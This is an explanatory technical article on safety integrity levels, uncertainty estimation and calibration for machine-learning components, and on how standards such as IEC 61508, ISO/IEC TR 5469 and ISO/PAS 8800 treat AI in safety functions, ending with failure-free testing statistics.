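# Safety integrity levels and uncertainty estimation for machine-learning components

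## What are a safety integrity level and an uncertainty estimate?

Functional safety is the part of safety engineering that deals with automatic protection, such as a switch that stops a motor when somebody opens a guard. Engineers grade each protective action by how dependable it must be, and the best-known grades are the four safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The grades were developed for relays, sensors and hand-written programs. A learned component, by contrast, is a software element whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. Learned components make errors that testing cannot rule out, so engineers add methods that produce an uncertainty estimate, a number or set that accompanies an output and indicates how likely the output is to be wrong or how far off it may be.

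IEC's basic guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. For example, a thermal sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before the windings overheat provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation on the same windings guards against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't respond to any input. Cutting the power is a safety function, which is an action that a system must carry out to bring equipment into a safe state or keep it there.

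The guide uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Hazard analysis identifies what the safety function must do: once the cover has risen 5 mm, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. Risk assessment determines how dependable the function must be, based on how bad the injury would be (an amputated hand or only a bruise) and how often anyone lifts the cover (many times a day or less than once a month). For this machine, IEC picks SIL 2 without showing a calculation.

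IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable electronic systems in any industry, and committees have built narrower standards on it for process plants, railways, machinery and cars. The first three of its seven parts contain the general, hardware and software requirements. The requirements cover a system from first concept through design, operation and modification to scrapping. The current edition dates from 2010. A draft of the third edition's first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), went out for voting in February 2025 and may still change. The 61508 Association, a cross-industry group that helps revise the standard, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

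A SIL applies to the whole chain of components that carries out a safety function. For the blade, the chain runs from the switch on the cover through the circuit and contactors to the motor and brake. If a camera replaces the cover, a neural network is used to detect people in the images, and a controller stops the machine when somebody comes too close. The SIL still applies to the whole function of stopping the machine. In the 2025 draft, IEC notes that engineers may apply the standard to part of a safety function, but the standard gives no final SIL for a part. "A SIL 2 camera" is therefore an imprecise term for a camera suitable for use in a SIL 2 function, and the network inside it can account for only a share of the failures that SIL 2 permits.

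### The four levels and how a function gets one

Each level limits dangerous failures, which are those that leave people unprotected. For example, the network fails dangerously if it misses a person, but not if it mistakes a coat stand for one, which stops the machine unnecessarily and interrupts production. The limit applies to either the average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD) or the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH).

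| Level | PFD (low demand) | PFH (high demand or continuous) | Upper limit in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | ≥ 10⁻² to < 10⁻¹ | ≥ 10⁻⁶ to < 10⁻⁵ | 1 failure in 10 demands, or in 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | ≥ 10⁻³ to < 10⁻² | ≥ 10⁻⁷ to < 10⁻⁶ | 1 failure in 100 demands, or in 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | ≥ 10⁻⁴ to < 10⁻³ | ≥ 10⁻⁸ to < 10⁻⁷ | 1 failure in 1,000 demands, or in 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | ≥ 10⁻⁵ to < 10⁻⁴ | ≥ 10⁻⁹ to < 10⁻⁸ | 1 failure in 10,000 demands, or in 100 million hours |

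The verbal descriptions of these figures follow a manual from Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors. Ten million hours is about 1,140 years, so nobody can confirm a SIL 3 figure by watching one machine.

Which column applies depends on whether the equipment needs the safety function more than once a year. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* explains that in demand mode, the safety system has no influence on the equipment until a demand arises. A typical example is an emergency shutdown that a plant needs once a decade. At one demand a year, the two columns roughly agree. A PFD of 0.01 then gives 0.01 dangerous events a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is close to the upper limit of SIL 2 in the hourly column.

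For low demand, the arithmetic behind an assignment is one multiplication. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reprints explanatory text from IEC, gives it as

h = d × PFD

where d is the rate at which demands arise and h is the rate at which the hazard gets past the safety function. Suppose a dangerous condition arises 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and the risk assessment tolerates 0.0002 harmful events a year, or one in 5,000 years. The required PFD is 0.0002 / 0.1 = 0.002. This lies between 0.001 and 0.01, so the function needs SIL 2. Put the other way round, the function must cut the risk by a factor of 500. Most engineers give the name "risk reduction factor" to that 500, though the Omron page gives it to the inverse, 0.002.

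The level alone doesn't give the required PFD, because each level covers a range. A design with a PFD of 0.009 also falls within the SIL 2 band, but here it would let through 0.0009 events a year, four and a half times the tolerable rate set in the assessment. The specification therefore has to include the required PFD as well as the level.

The multiplication is also valid only if the safety system is sufficiently independent of the equipment and its ordinary controls. If a robot steers by the same camera that its safety function uses to stop it, dirt on the lens could send the arm towards a worker and hide the worker from the safety function at the same time. The two rates can then no longer be multiplied. Omron says more generally that common causes of failure raise the hazard rate or put more demands on other safety systems.

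People approach the machine far more often than once a year, so the camera falls under the hourly column. In that column, the frequency of dangerous failure is the hazard rate and isn't multiplied by a demand rate. Suppose people approach ten times an hour, the function needs SIL 2, and every missed approach counts as a dangerous failure. The limit of 10⁻⁶ an hour then allows fewer than one miss in ten million approaches. The required accuracy is even higher when counted per image. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) calculated that a model processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to stay within one failure per 1,000 hours, roughly the loosest target in aviation. That calculation counts every wrong image as a failure, which is too strict for a camera that takes ten more images in the next second. It is perhaps less so than it seems, because a network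 that misses a person in one image may well miss the same person in the next.

IEC does not prescribe a method for choosing a level. Part 5 of the standard gives several example methods, some of which use tables of severity against likelihood instead of numbers. The lowest targets the standard sets for a single safety-related system are a PFD of 10⁻⁵ and a PFH of 10⁻⁹, which IEC considers to be what relatively complex systems can achieve at present. The standard does not cover a function that needs less than SIL 1 if one system can meet the tolerable risk on its own. If one system performs several safety functions, the strictest of their levels applies to the whole system unless the designers keep the functions sufficiently independent of each other.

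### Random failures and systematic faults

The table suggests that a SIL is a measured failure rate. For most software it is nothing of the kind.

Random hardware failures come from wear and physical decay, such as a relay contact welding shut or a transistor aging. Nobody can predict when a given part will fail, but manufacturers see many thousands of parts and can count failures per hour of use. Engineers use a laborious but well-understood calculation to turn those counts into a PFD or PFH for the chain, allowing for redundancy and how often maintenance staff test it.

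Systematic faults are mistakes, such as incorrect specifications, omissions from the safety requirements and software errors. IEC's 2004 guide lists these among the causes of dangerous failure, alongside random hardware mechanisms. If a programmer types "greater than" instead of "less than", every copy of the product contains the fault and will fail in the same way each time the triggering conditions return, so installing a second identical copy does not help. There are also no worn parts to count. A program either contains such a fault or does not, and the people who wrote it do not know which.

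In the draft third edition of its standard, IEC concedes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". A developer may still claim that a safety function meets its target figure, provided the development met all the standard's requirements, including its prescribed techniques for avoiding and controlling faults. Similarly, according to the airborne software standard DO-178C, which Lohn quotes, nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error the way they quantify random hardware failures.

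So the SIL 2 figure for a relay is calculated, while the figure for a program is closer to a presumption based on good practice. Saying that software is fit for SIL 2 because its developers followed the SIL 2 process is somewhat circular. The claim still has some basis, because IEC drew the requirements from practical experience in industry, where people have used such processes on conventional software for decades. This suggests that the presumption is weaker for a technology without that history, though that is an inference and not a rule of the standard.

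An element's systematic capability comes from its development process. It expresses confidence, on a scale from SC 1 to SC 4, that the element is free enough of design faults for use at the corresponding SIL. The required SIL applies to the safety function, while the achieved systematic capability applies to an element. People often confuse the two, and IEC lists the distinction among the points clarified in the new draft. A design must meet requirements for calculated failure probability, minimum hardware redundancy and the systematic capability of its elements. In a simple chain, the weakest element limits the SIL that the function can achieve. Even if the calculated failure probability for the camera system's hardware is only 10⁻⁸ an hour, the function is limited to SIL 1 if the image software reaches only SC 1.

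Part 3 of the edition in force, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), contains tables that grade software techniques and measures by the systematic capability that the software needs. Each row names a technique, and each column gives its mark for one level. The marks are "HR" for highly recommended, "R" for recommended, "NR" for not recommended, and a dash for no recommendation for or against. A developer may leave out a highly recommended technique or use one marked "NR", but must then give reasons that an assessor accepts.

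Higher levels have more demanding requirements. For example, a team at a lower level may have to show that its tests take every branch in the code. Higher levels use a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

A learned component doesn't fit neatly into this division. Its errors are systematic, because a network with fixed weights (the numbers set during training) gives the same wrong answer whenever it receives the same image, and so does every copy of it. Yet its developers usually describe it by an error rate on test images, which looks much like a hardware failure rate. This similarity can mislead, because parts in separate machines mostly wear out at different times, while a network that misses crouching workers in grey overalls misses them in every factory that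 bought it. In a factory where many people crouch in grey overalls, the error rate will be far higher than the one on the data sheet.

### The scales for cars, aircraft and machinery

Carmakers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run from A (lowest) to D (highest). They come from ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508 to road vehicles. An ASIL starts from a qualitative rating of the hazard on three scales, whereas a SIL expresses how far a function must limit dangerous failures. Lohn describes the three scales as severity, from S1 (light and moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain); exposure, from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability); and controllability, from C1 (simple to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

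The table that turns these ratings into a level is equivalent to adding the three digits. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals, which make up 18 of the 36 combinations, carry no ASIL. Only one combination gives D. Lohn's examples include an airbag that fires without cause (ASIL D), a failed brake light (ASIL B) and the loss of the rear lights on both sides (ASIL A).

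Controllability is the part of the scheme with no counterpart in the SIL multiplication. A hazard with the worst severity and exposure gets ASIL B if a typical driver can easily deal with it. Without a driver, the same hazard gets ASIL D, even if the car is just as reliable, because nobody is there to correct its mistakes.

Aviation uses design assurance levels, which run from A, the most demanding, to E, the least. The level depends on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft, rated as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or no effect. As rough guideposts, Lohn gives 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for level A, 10⁻⁷ for B, 10⁻⁵ for C and 10⁻³ for D. Given what DO-178C states about software errors, it would be a mistake to treat these as measured rates for the software itself.

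Machine builders mostly use the performance levels of ISO 13849, which run from "a" (the weakest) to "e" (the strongest). Each level corresponds to a band of PFH, from just under 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour at the weak end of level a to 10⁻⁸ at the strong end of level e. The level also depends on architecture. A single channel without self-testing can reach level c at most, however reliable its parts, and level e requires redundancy. Someone who installs the camera beside a machine may well have to meet a performance level rather than a SIL directly.

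Tables that match these grades to one another are common, but they disagree. Lohn places ASIL D next to SIL 4, while commercial comparisons have tended to place it next to SIL 3. They disagree partly because Lohn's table gives 10⁻⁸ an hour for ASIL D, which is both the upper limit of SIL 4 and the lower limit of SIL 3. ISO 26262 offers no conversion. Even if the rates matched exactly, a larger difference would remain, because an ASIL takes account of a driver's reactions and covers at most the occupants of a loaded van, whereas aviation's level A has to cover a full airliner. An engineer can use a conversion to judge roughly how strict another standard's grade is, but not to transfer a claim from one standard to another.

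### Uncertainty, calibration and unfamiliar inputs

For each camera image, the network outputs "person" or "clear" and a score such as 0.97. The score is an uncertainty estimate if it is meant as the probability that the answer is right. An uncertainty estimate can also be an interval or a set of labels. For example, a network that measures distance might output "between 2.1 and 2.9 metres", and a classifier might output "person or forklift". The relevant property of an interval or set is its coverage, the probability that it contains the true value.

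The uncertainty can have two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise that no amount of training can remove. For example, at dusk the camera might record a grey shape forty pixels tall that might be a worker or a coat on a hook, and the picture does not contain enough information to tell which. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge. If the training images showed only people on foot, the network may have difficulty recognising a person in a wheelchair, even in a brightly lit picture that a human would find easy.

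The distinction matters because the two kinds of uncertainty have different remedies, and the kind cannot be determined from a single score of 0.6. Better lighting or a thermal sensor helps with the grey shape, while the other case calls for pictures of wheelchair users. Noise is "irreducible" only for a given input. A thermal sensor removes noise that seemed final, because the coat and the worker look different to it.

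Epistemic uncertainty is somewhat like a systematic fault, since more knowledge reduces both, but aleatoric uncertainty is not like random hardware failure. When the network mistakes the grey shape for a coat, no part has broken, and the failure statistics of camera parts don't help predict how often the mistake will happen.

A score is useful only if it corresponds to something that people can observe, and the usual test is calibration: agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of correct outputs. In symbols, a model is calibrated if

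P(output is correct | stated confidence = p) = p for every value of p.

Engineers can check a model's confidence by counting how many of its outputs were right. Of 1,000 outputs with a confidence near 0.9, about 900 should be right. If only 700 were right, the model is overconfident.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If one image in twenty shows a person, a model that ignores the image and always reports a 5 per cent chance of a person is perfectly calibrated. A model can also be calibrated on average but overconfident in some conditions. If a camera is right every time in daylight and 90 per cent of the time in dim light, and a tenth of its images are taken in dim light, it is right 99 per cent of the time overall. A constant confidence of 0.99 is then calibrated, even though one in ten answers in dim light is wrong.

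For functional safety, a high, well-calibrated confidence score cannot replace the miss rate, because calibration and PFD condition on different things. Suppose a network classifies 100,000 images, of which 1,000 show a person. It answers "clear" for all 99,000 empty scenes and for 50 of the 1,000 people. Of its 99,050 "clear" answers, 50 are wrong, so a confidence of 99.95 per cent in each of them is correctly calibrated. PFD, however, is the probability that the protection fails given that somebody needs it. The network missed one person in twenty, a rate of 0.05, which as a PFD would lie in the SIL 1 band. If people appeared only a tenth as often, the calibrated confidence would rise to 99.995 per cent, but the network would still miss one in twenty.

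Developers normally get these counts by testing a model on images that they held back from training. Lohn points out that they almost always draw these test images at random from the same collection as the training images. Such inputs are in-distribution. An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data on which the developers trained and tested the model, such as the first image of a wheelchair, an image taken through a fogged lens, or an image of a new uniform with reflective stripes. The border between the two is not sharp. In Lohn's experiments on networks from 2020, accuracy fell gradually as inputs became less like the training data.

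An out-of-distribution input raises epistemic uncertainty, so a good estimate would give it a lower confidence score. Calibration doesn't guarantee this, because the check compares scores with outcomes only on the collected images. A network that passed the check on clear images may still assign a score of 0.99 to a fogged one.

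## What do the functional-safety standards allow a learned component to do?

The current edition of IEC 61508 contains almost nothing about learned components. Its main entry on artificial intelligence is a row in a table of software techniques, which covers a different use of AI from detecting people in camera images. Standards committees have since published a scheme that classifies AI by technology and role, and have drafted a third edition of IEC 61508 that refers to it. So far the rules broadly allow AI outside the safety function, but they are unfinished for AI that performs it.

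### The row on AI in the 2010 edition

Table A.2 of IEC 61508-3 lists techniques for designing software architecture. IEC marks row 5, AI for fault correction, as not recommended (NR) at SIL 2 to SIL 4. An NR mark allows justified exceptions, so row 5 doesn't ban AI even for fault correction. Row 6 has the same marks and covers dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges itself while it runs, for example by moving a task off a failed processor.

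In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband of the train maker Siemens Mobility and Schäbe of the testing company TÜV Rheinland traced the row to its explanation in Part 7 of the standard. There, IEC describes AI as a support for forecasting and correcting faults and for maintaining and supervising a system. It adds that the AI's rules might come directly from the specification, so that engineers can check them against it. That sounds like the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s. A neural network has no such rules, since its weights come from data and don't correspond to any line of a specification.

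Suppose a pressure sensor gives implausible readings. A fault-correcting program might estimate the pressure and let the plant keep running. The plant would depend on that estimate in a situation nobody had planned for or tested. Braband and Schäbe argue that this use of AI would make the control system unpredictable, which would explain the marks. The camera's network is different because it checks every image for people, whether or not anything has failed. They say it "would be a feature" of the control system, and it doesn't react to faults in that system. On their reading, row 5 doesn't settle whether AI may perform a safety function.

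Others read the row more broadly. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), the standard clearly does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, with no restriction to fault correction. The paper points to a companion table, C.2, and lists properties of good software that AI may make harder to achieve:

- correctness with respect to the safety requirements
- freedom from design faults
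- simplicity and understandability
- predictable behaviour
- a design that engineers can verify and test

Braband and Schäbe have the better reading of the row, since its title names fault correction. But a developer gains little from this reading, because the rest of Part 3 still applies and the properties in Table C.2 are just as hard to show for the camera. One requirement is that tests exercise every branch in the code. A typical image network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a handful of images may be enough to do this. Branch coverage then shows that the program applies its weights faithfully, but not whether those weights recognise a person in a wheelchair.

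Braband and Schäbe also asked whether AI needs a SIL at all. Engineers determine a SIL from the consequences of the control system failing, treating the system as a black box that could contain relays, a hand-written program or a neural network. A robot that carries patients would surely need a SIL, while an assistance system normally wouldn't if a human can always override it. AI affects only the next step, showing that the system achieves its SIL. For that step, Braband and Schäbe propose to treat the AI's errors statistically and count them toward the limit on random failures.

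### Technology classes and usage levels

In January 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. According to the report, mature functional-safety standards don't deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it. As a technical report, it sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. Its vocabulary still matters, because the draft third edition of IEC 61508 uses it.

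ISO/IEC explains why AI needs separate treatment. Engineers know a lot about avoiding systematic faults in ordinary software, where they write a specification first and check each later step against it. With machine learning, the data largely define the behaviour. For example, nobody specifies what a person looks like in pixels, so a reviewer has no specification to check a network that detects people against.

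*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) summarises the report's three classes of AI technology. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing functional-safety standards. They can do so only partly for class II, and the existing techniques don't work for class III.

The report's introduction partly explains what separates the classes. Where a known scientific relationship links the inputs to the output, ISO/IEC expects a transparent and sufficiently complete model, and developers can show that it is compatible with functional-safety requirements. An example might be a program that estimates a motor winding's temperature from the current, using a standard heating equation with two coefficients fitted to measurements. An engineer can read the equation, check the coefficients and work out the largest possible error,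 so the program would probably be class I even though it learned its coefficients. No equation describes what a person looks like, so the camera's network is class II at best. ISO/IEC intends the scheme for judging a technology in a specific application, so knowing that a component is a neural network isn't enough to determine its class.

The second grading, the usage level, describes the role of the AI. It has six steps from A1 to D.

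| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | A network decides whether to stop the machine |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A network looks for signs of wear in the brake |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system and plays no part once it runs (B1 if the resulting function can decide automatically, B2 if not) | A network proposes test cases for the stop controller |
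| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A network controls the process that the safety function protects |
| D | Stays outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of segregation and limits on its behaviour | A network forecasts conditions for operators, beside an independent shutdown system |

The class and usage level are both distinct from the SIL. A camera that stops a machine is at usage level A1 whether the machine can bruise a finger or kill somebody, but the required SIL differs between the two cases. ISO/IEC combines class and usage level into a qualitative overview of relative risk, so a class II network at level A1 calls for more caution than the same network at level D.

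The camera is the most difficult of three practical cases. It performs the safety function at level A1 with class II technology, and existing standards cover it only in part. If engineers let it keep learning on site, they also lose much of their evidence. ISO/IEC warns that continuous improvement of a model undermines verification, because the model's behaviour moves away from what the developers tested.

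In the second case, a learned controller runs an industrial heater, and a conventional thermal switch cuts the power if the heater gets too hot. The switch is the safety function and contains no AI. The controller is at level C because it can change how often the switch has to act. With the earlier figures of 0.1 demands a year and a PFD of 0.002, the heater overheats dangerously 0.0002 times a year. If the controller lets the heater get too hot once a year, the rate rises to 0.002 a year, ten times what the risk assessment allowed, even though the switch is unchanged. The designers therefore need either a credible upper limit on the demands that the controller causes or a better switch.

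In the third case, from *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, the AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread so that operators better understand the situation. A separate emergency shutdown system, with a conventional logic solver, performs the safety function. The paper places the AI at level D and argues that existing risk-reduction measures are therefore sufficient. At this level, the paper also accepts models that update themselves during operation.

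Level D is a strong claim for a system meant to influence people. An operator who trusts a wrong forecast might walk into a room full of hydrogen or delay an evacuation. If the shutdown system reduces the risk enough regardless of what operators do, level D is right. If the risk assessment depends on operators behaving sensibly, the forecast has an indirect effect on safety and level C seems to fit better. In this case the uncertainty estimate helps a person judge a forecast, and nobody uses it to claim a SIL.

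### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC's February 2025 draft of the third edition brings AI into the scope of the standard for the first time. According to the scope in Part 1, IEC intends the standard to apply to class I algorithms as it would to any software. It also applies to class II algorithms, in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was not finished when the draft went out. The scope contains no such statement for class III algorithms.

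According to a note in the draft, the SIL concept can also apply to the hardware that runs algorithms of any class, including class III. This is sensible, because a processor wears out in the same way whatever program it runs, but it is easy to misunderstand. A supplier could truthfully describe a processor as suitable for SIL 2 functions while the network running on it is class III. The claim would cover hardware faults, such as a failed transistor or a corrupted memory cell, but not the network's failure to detect a person when the hardware is working correctly.

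Part 3, on software, is less clear. Its draft scope states that the document "does apply" to class I algorithms, then lists "software technology class II and III" without any condition (IEC, 2025). Read literally, Part 3 covers class III software without extra requirements, which contradicts Part 1. The same wording appears in the copy of the draft that BSI, the British national standards body, released for public comment. The most likely explanation is a missing phrase. The cross-references also differ. For the definitions of the classes, Part 1 cites clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 of Part 4, while Part 3 cites clauses 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. The contents list in the draft of Part 4 shows 3.2.17 as a way of checking the output of software tools. It would be unwise to base a class III product on the wording of Part 3.

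The draft doesn't contain new techniques for AI either. IEC explains in the foreword to Part 3 that the only material on AI is references in the scope to outside guidance. Part 3 does have a new annex on "data driven systems", but its headings concern ordinary configuration data, such as a table of alarm limits, rather than machine learning. They cover programs with few or many configurable parameters and the tools for setting them.

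IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 on 1 June 2026, and voting on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026. IEC's summary of Part 1 already uses the designation "IEC 61508-1:2026", but the listing still showed the standard as in development after the vote closed. The 61508 Association's forecast of early 2027 therefore looks plausible.

The summary of the final draft of Part 1 mentions a clarification on AI and software technology classes, with references to outside guidance. It omits the sentence on class II, so the 2025 draft remains the best public indication of the final scope. IEC's list of changes to Part 3 no longer includes AI. The committee may have removed the garbled item or only shortened the list. The 2010 edition, including its row on fault correction, remains in force until the new edition is published.

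### ISO/IEC TS 22440

For class II, much depends on ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is a technical specification and so can contain requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples of application. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a joint working group of the international AI committee and the IEC committee behind IEC 61508. This collaboration makes TS 22440 and IEC 61508 less likely to contradict each other.

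Part 1 will set requirements for processes, methods, techniques and architectures, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. It covers the same three uses as the 2024 report: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment run by AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. DIN says developers are to use Part 1 together with the applicable functional-safety standards, so the camera system would have to meet both Part 1 and IEC 61508.

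ISO/IEC registered Parts 1 and 2 as projects on 6 May 2024. Part 3 has reached committee draft, an early text that national bodies comment on before any final vote, and comments closed on 11 April 2026. Public listings don't show a published version of any part. If the third edition of IEC 61508 comes out first with the scope of the 2025 draft, it will allow class II algorithms on condition that developers meet requirements that haven't yet been published. Developers could work from a draft, but assessors would have no settled text to assess them against.

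### Cars

ISO 26262, which defines the ASILs, doesn't mention AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* describes it as the only safety standard known to the paper's authors that allows AI, on the grounds that a standard can't advise against something it doesn't mention. This permission is limited, because developers are still expected to write software requirements and trace them into the design and the tests, and learned components fit that process as poorly in cars as in factories.

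Another gap is that ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a short circuit or a programming mistake. A neural network can overlook a cyclist at dusk even when it is working as designed and the hardware has no faults. Carmakers treat such cases as performance limits under a different standard, ISO 21448, which ISO/IEC names as one of the international standards with content on AI.

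In December 2024 ISO published the specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. One clause concerns how to apply ISO 26262 to the development of AI systems, so the new document supplements that standard rather than replacing it. Other clauses cover a learned component's safety requirements, data, testing, safety analysis and measures during operation. The specification treats data much as other standards treat code, with a dataset life cycle that runs from requirements and design through verification to maintenance. A later clause covers retraining a model and approving it again.

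ISO/PAS 8800 differs most from IEC 61508 in the weight it places on an assurance argument, a structured case, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough in its intended use. Under IEC 61508, a developer can show that the team applied the techniques a table lists as highly recommended. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer has to argue why the evidence is good enough, and ISO separately addresses the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. This suits learned components better, because an error rate on test images is useful evidence but seldom sufficient. It also leaves more to the assessor's judgment, with fewer fixed criteria to guide it.

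The document is still changing. ISO's (2026) list of new work items includes February 2026 proposals for two separate parts, one on definitions and concepts and one on general requirements.

### Aircraft, railways and machinery

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* claims that the software standards for aviation (DO-178C) and nuclear power (IEC 60880) ban AI at high integrity levels. For aviation, "ban" seems too strong. DO-178C sets objectives for developers, such as tracing every piece of code to a requirement, and a learned component has no natural way to meet them. That is a serious obstacle but not a ban, since new guidance can supply other objectives. In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued non-binding guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and late in 2025 it consulted on a first set of formal provisions. This work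 suggests that the agency does not intend to exclude machine learning altogether.

Railway standards derive from IEC 61508, and *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* describes the standards that IEC 61508 influenced as equally rigid about AI. If so, railway engineers face the same dispute over what the row on fault correction covers. One of the authors who argue for the narrow reading works for a train maker, which suggests that the question matters in practice for railways.

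*AI at work* (2021) explains that ISO 12100, the basic standard for machine safety, refers its users to IEC 61508 for software. IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, which machine builders use for control systems, also derive from IEC 61508. IEC's list of main changes in the current version of IEC 62061 includes security, periodic testing and software, but not AI. For learned components, machine builders therefore depend largely on whether and how IEC 61508 changes.

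*AI at work* also describes an earlier ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI, from 2020. For safety-critical functions, that report referred only to classic safety functions such as light barriers. A light barrier stops the machine when somebody breaks a beam, regardless of what the AI does. Relying on one for the SIL-rated protection remains the easiest design to defend under any of these standards. The camera can still slow the machine when people come near, which might avoid many full stops. But the barrier needs a fixed boundary, which a mobile robot or shared workspace may not have.

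The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027, requires an independent body to assess certain products before sale, including safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This clearly covers a camera that keeps learning in the factory. It is less clear whether it covers a network with fixed weights, whose behaviour stopped evolving after training. The regulation does not specify what evidence would be sufficient in either case.

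### Uncertainty methods and levels

No standard or public draft discussed here is known to tie a specific method of uncertainty estimation to a SIL, an ASIL or any other integrity level. The technique tables in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 were written for conventional software, and the draft third edition leaves AI to outside documents.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 comes fairly close to addressing this subject. Its chapter on control and mitigation includes detection mechanisms for switching, which hand control to another element when they detect a possible problem, and ensembles, which are groups of models that perform the same task. Uncertainty estimates can be useful for both. But the chapter's headings don't assign any of these measures to a SIL, and a technical report could not make such an assignment binding.

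ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on deriving safety requirements "to manage uncertainty" and another on metrics and thresholds. Managing uncertainty can include collecting more data or restricting where the car may drive, so the phrase doesn't specify a particular estimation method. The section headings don't divide the measures by ASIL either.

A programmer can cite a table row that requires MC/DC tests at a high level, but no row covers the use of an ensemble in a SIL 2 function. Neither a developer who wants to use one nor an assessor who wants to reject it can therefore cite the tables. Researchers have proposed their own pairings of methods and levels, but these have no official authority. Part 1 of ISO/IEC TS 22440 could change this, since it is to contain requirements on methods and techniques. For now, the developer has to justify both the method and the level claimed for it with evidence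 of how well the method works.

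## How much testing would prove that a learned component meets a level?

A developer who has to justify a level with evidence will probably start by testing the component on enough cases and counting the dangerous failures. For 95 per cent confidence, the number of demands or hours the component must complete with no dangerous failures is about three divided by the level's failure limit. SIL 1 in low-demand use requires 29 demands, which a small team could stage in an afternoon, while SIL 4 in continuous use requires 300 million hours. The formula holds only under certain conditions, several of which are hard to meet with a learned component.

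### A test without failures

Suppose the camera misses an approaching person with probability p, and one approach has no bearing on the next. The chance that it gets through n approaches without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer wants to rule out any p at or above the limit, so a camera exactly at the limit should have only a small chance of a clean run. Call that chance 1 − C, where C is the confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

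n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For C = 0.95 and p = 0.01, the upper PFD limit of SIL 2, the result is 298.1, so the test needs 299 approaches. When p is small, the result is close to 3/p at 95 per cent confidence, 4.6/p at 99 per cent and 6.9/p at 99.9 per cent.

For a failure rate of λ per hour, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT), so demonstrating that rate with confidence C takes T = −ln(1 − C)/λ hours without a failure, or about 3/λ at 95% confidence. For the upper PFH limit of SIL 2, 10⁻⁶ per hour, that is about 3 million hours, or 342 years for one camera. Under certain conditions, hours from several sites can be added together, and 500 cameras running day and night would then need about eight months.

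The 95 per cent means that a camera exactly at the limit would pass only one time in twenty. The chance that a camera which passed is below the limit also depends on how good such cameras were likely to be before the test. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) is therefore not quite right to describe the 95 per cent as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software has the required property.

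A camera must be much better than the SIL 2 limit to be likely to get through 299 approaches without missing anyone. With a PFD of 0.001, a tenth of the limit, it still has about a one-in-four chance of missing at least one person. For a 90% chance of passing, it would need a PFD of about 0.00035.

Developers can allow for a failure by testing longer. With one miss, showing that a component meets the SIL 2 limit takes 473 approaches instead of 299. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, explains how to do the same for operating hours with any number of failures. It adds that some engineers won't accept longer testing as a way to allow for systematic faults, and want the developer to fix the cause and restart the count.

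### Which end of the band

Braband and Schäbe, who proposed counting an AI's errors toward the limit on random failures, give 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1. This is ten times what the formula gives for the upper limit of the SIL 1 band, 10⁻⁵ an hour, because they use the lower limit, 10⁻⁶. Their figure agrees with Annex D of IEC 61508-7, which uses the lower limit for every level (IEC, 2000).

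| Level | Demands, upper limit | Demands, Annex D | Hours, upper limit | Hours, Annex D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 29 | 300 | 300,000 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 299 | 3,000 | 3 million | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 2,995 | 30,000 | 30 million | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 29,956 | 300,000 | 300 million | 3 billion |

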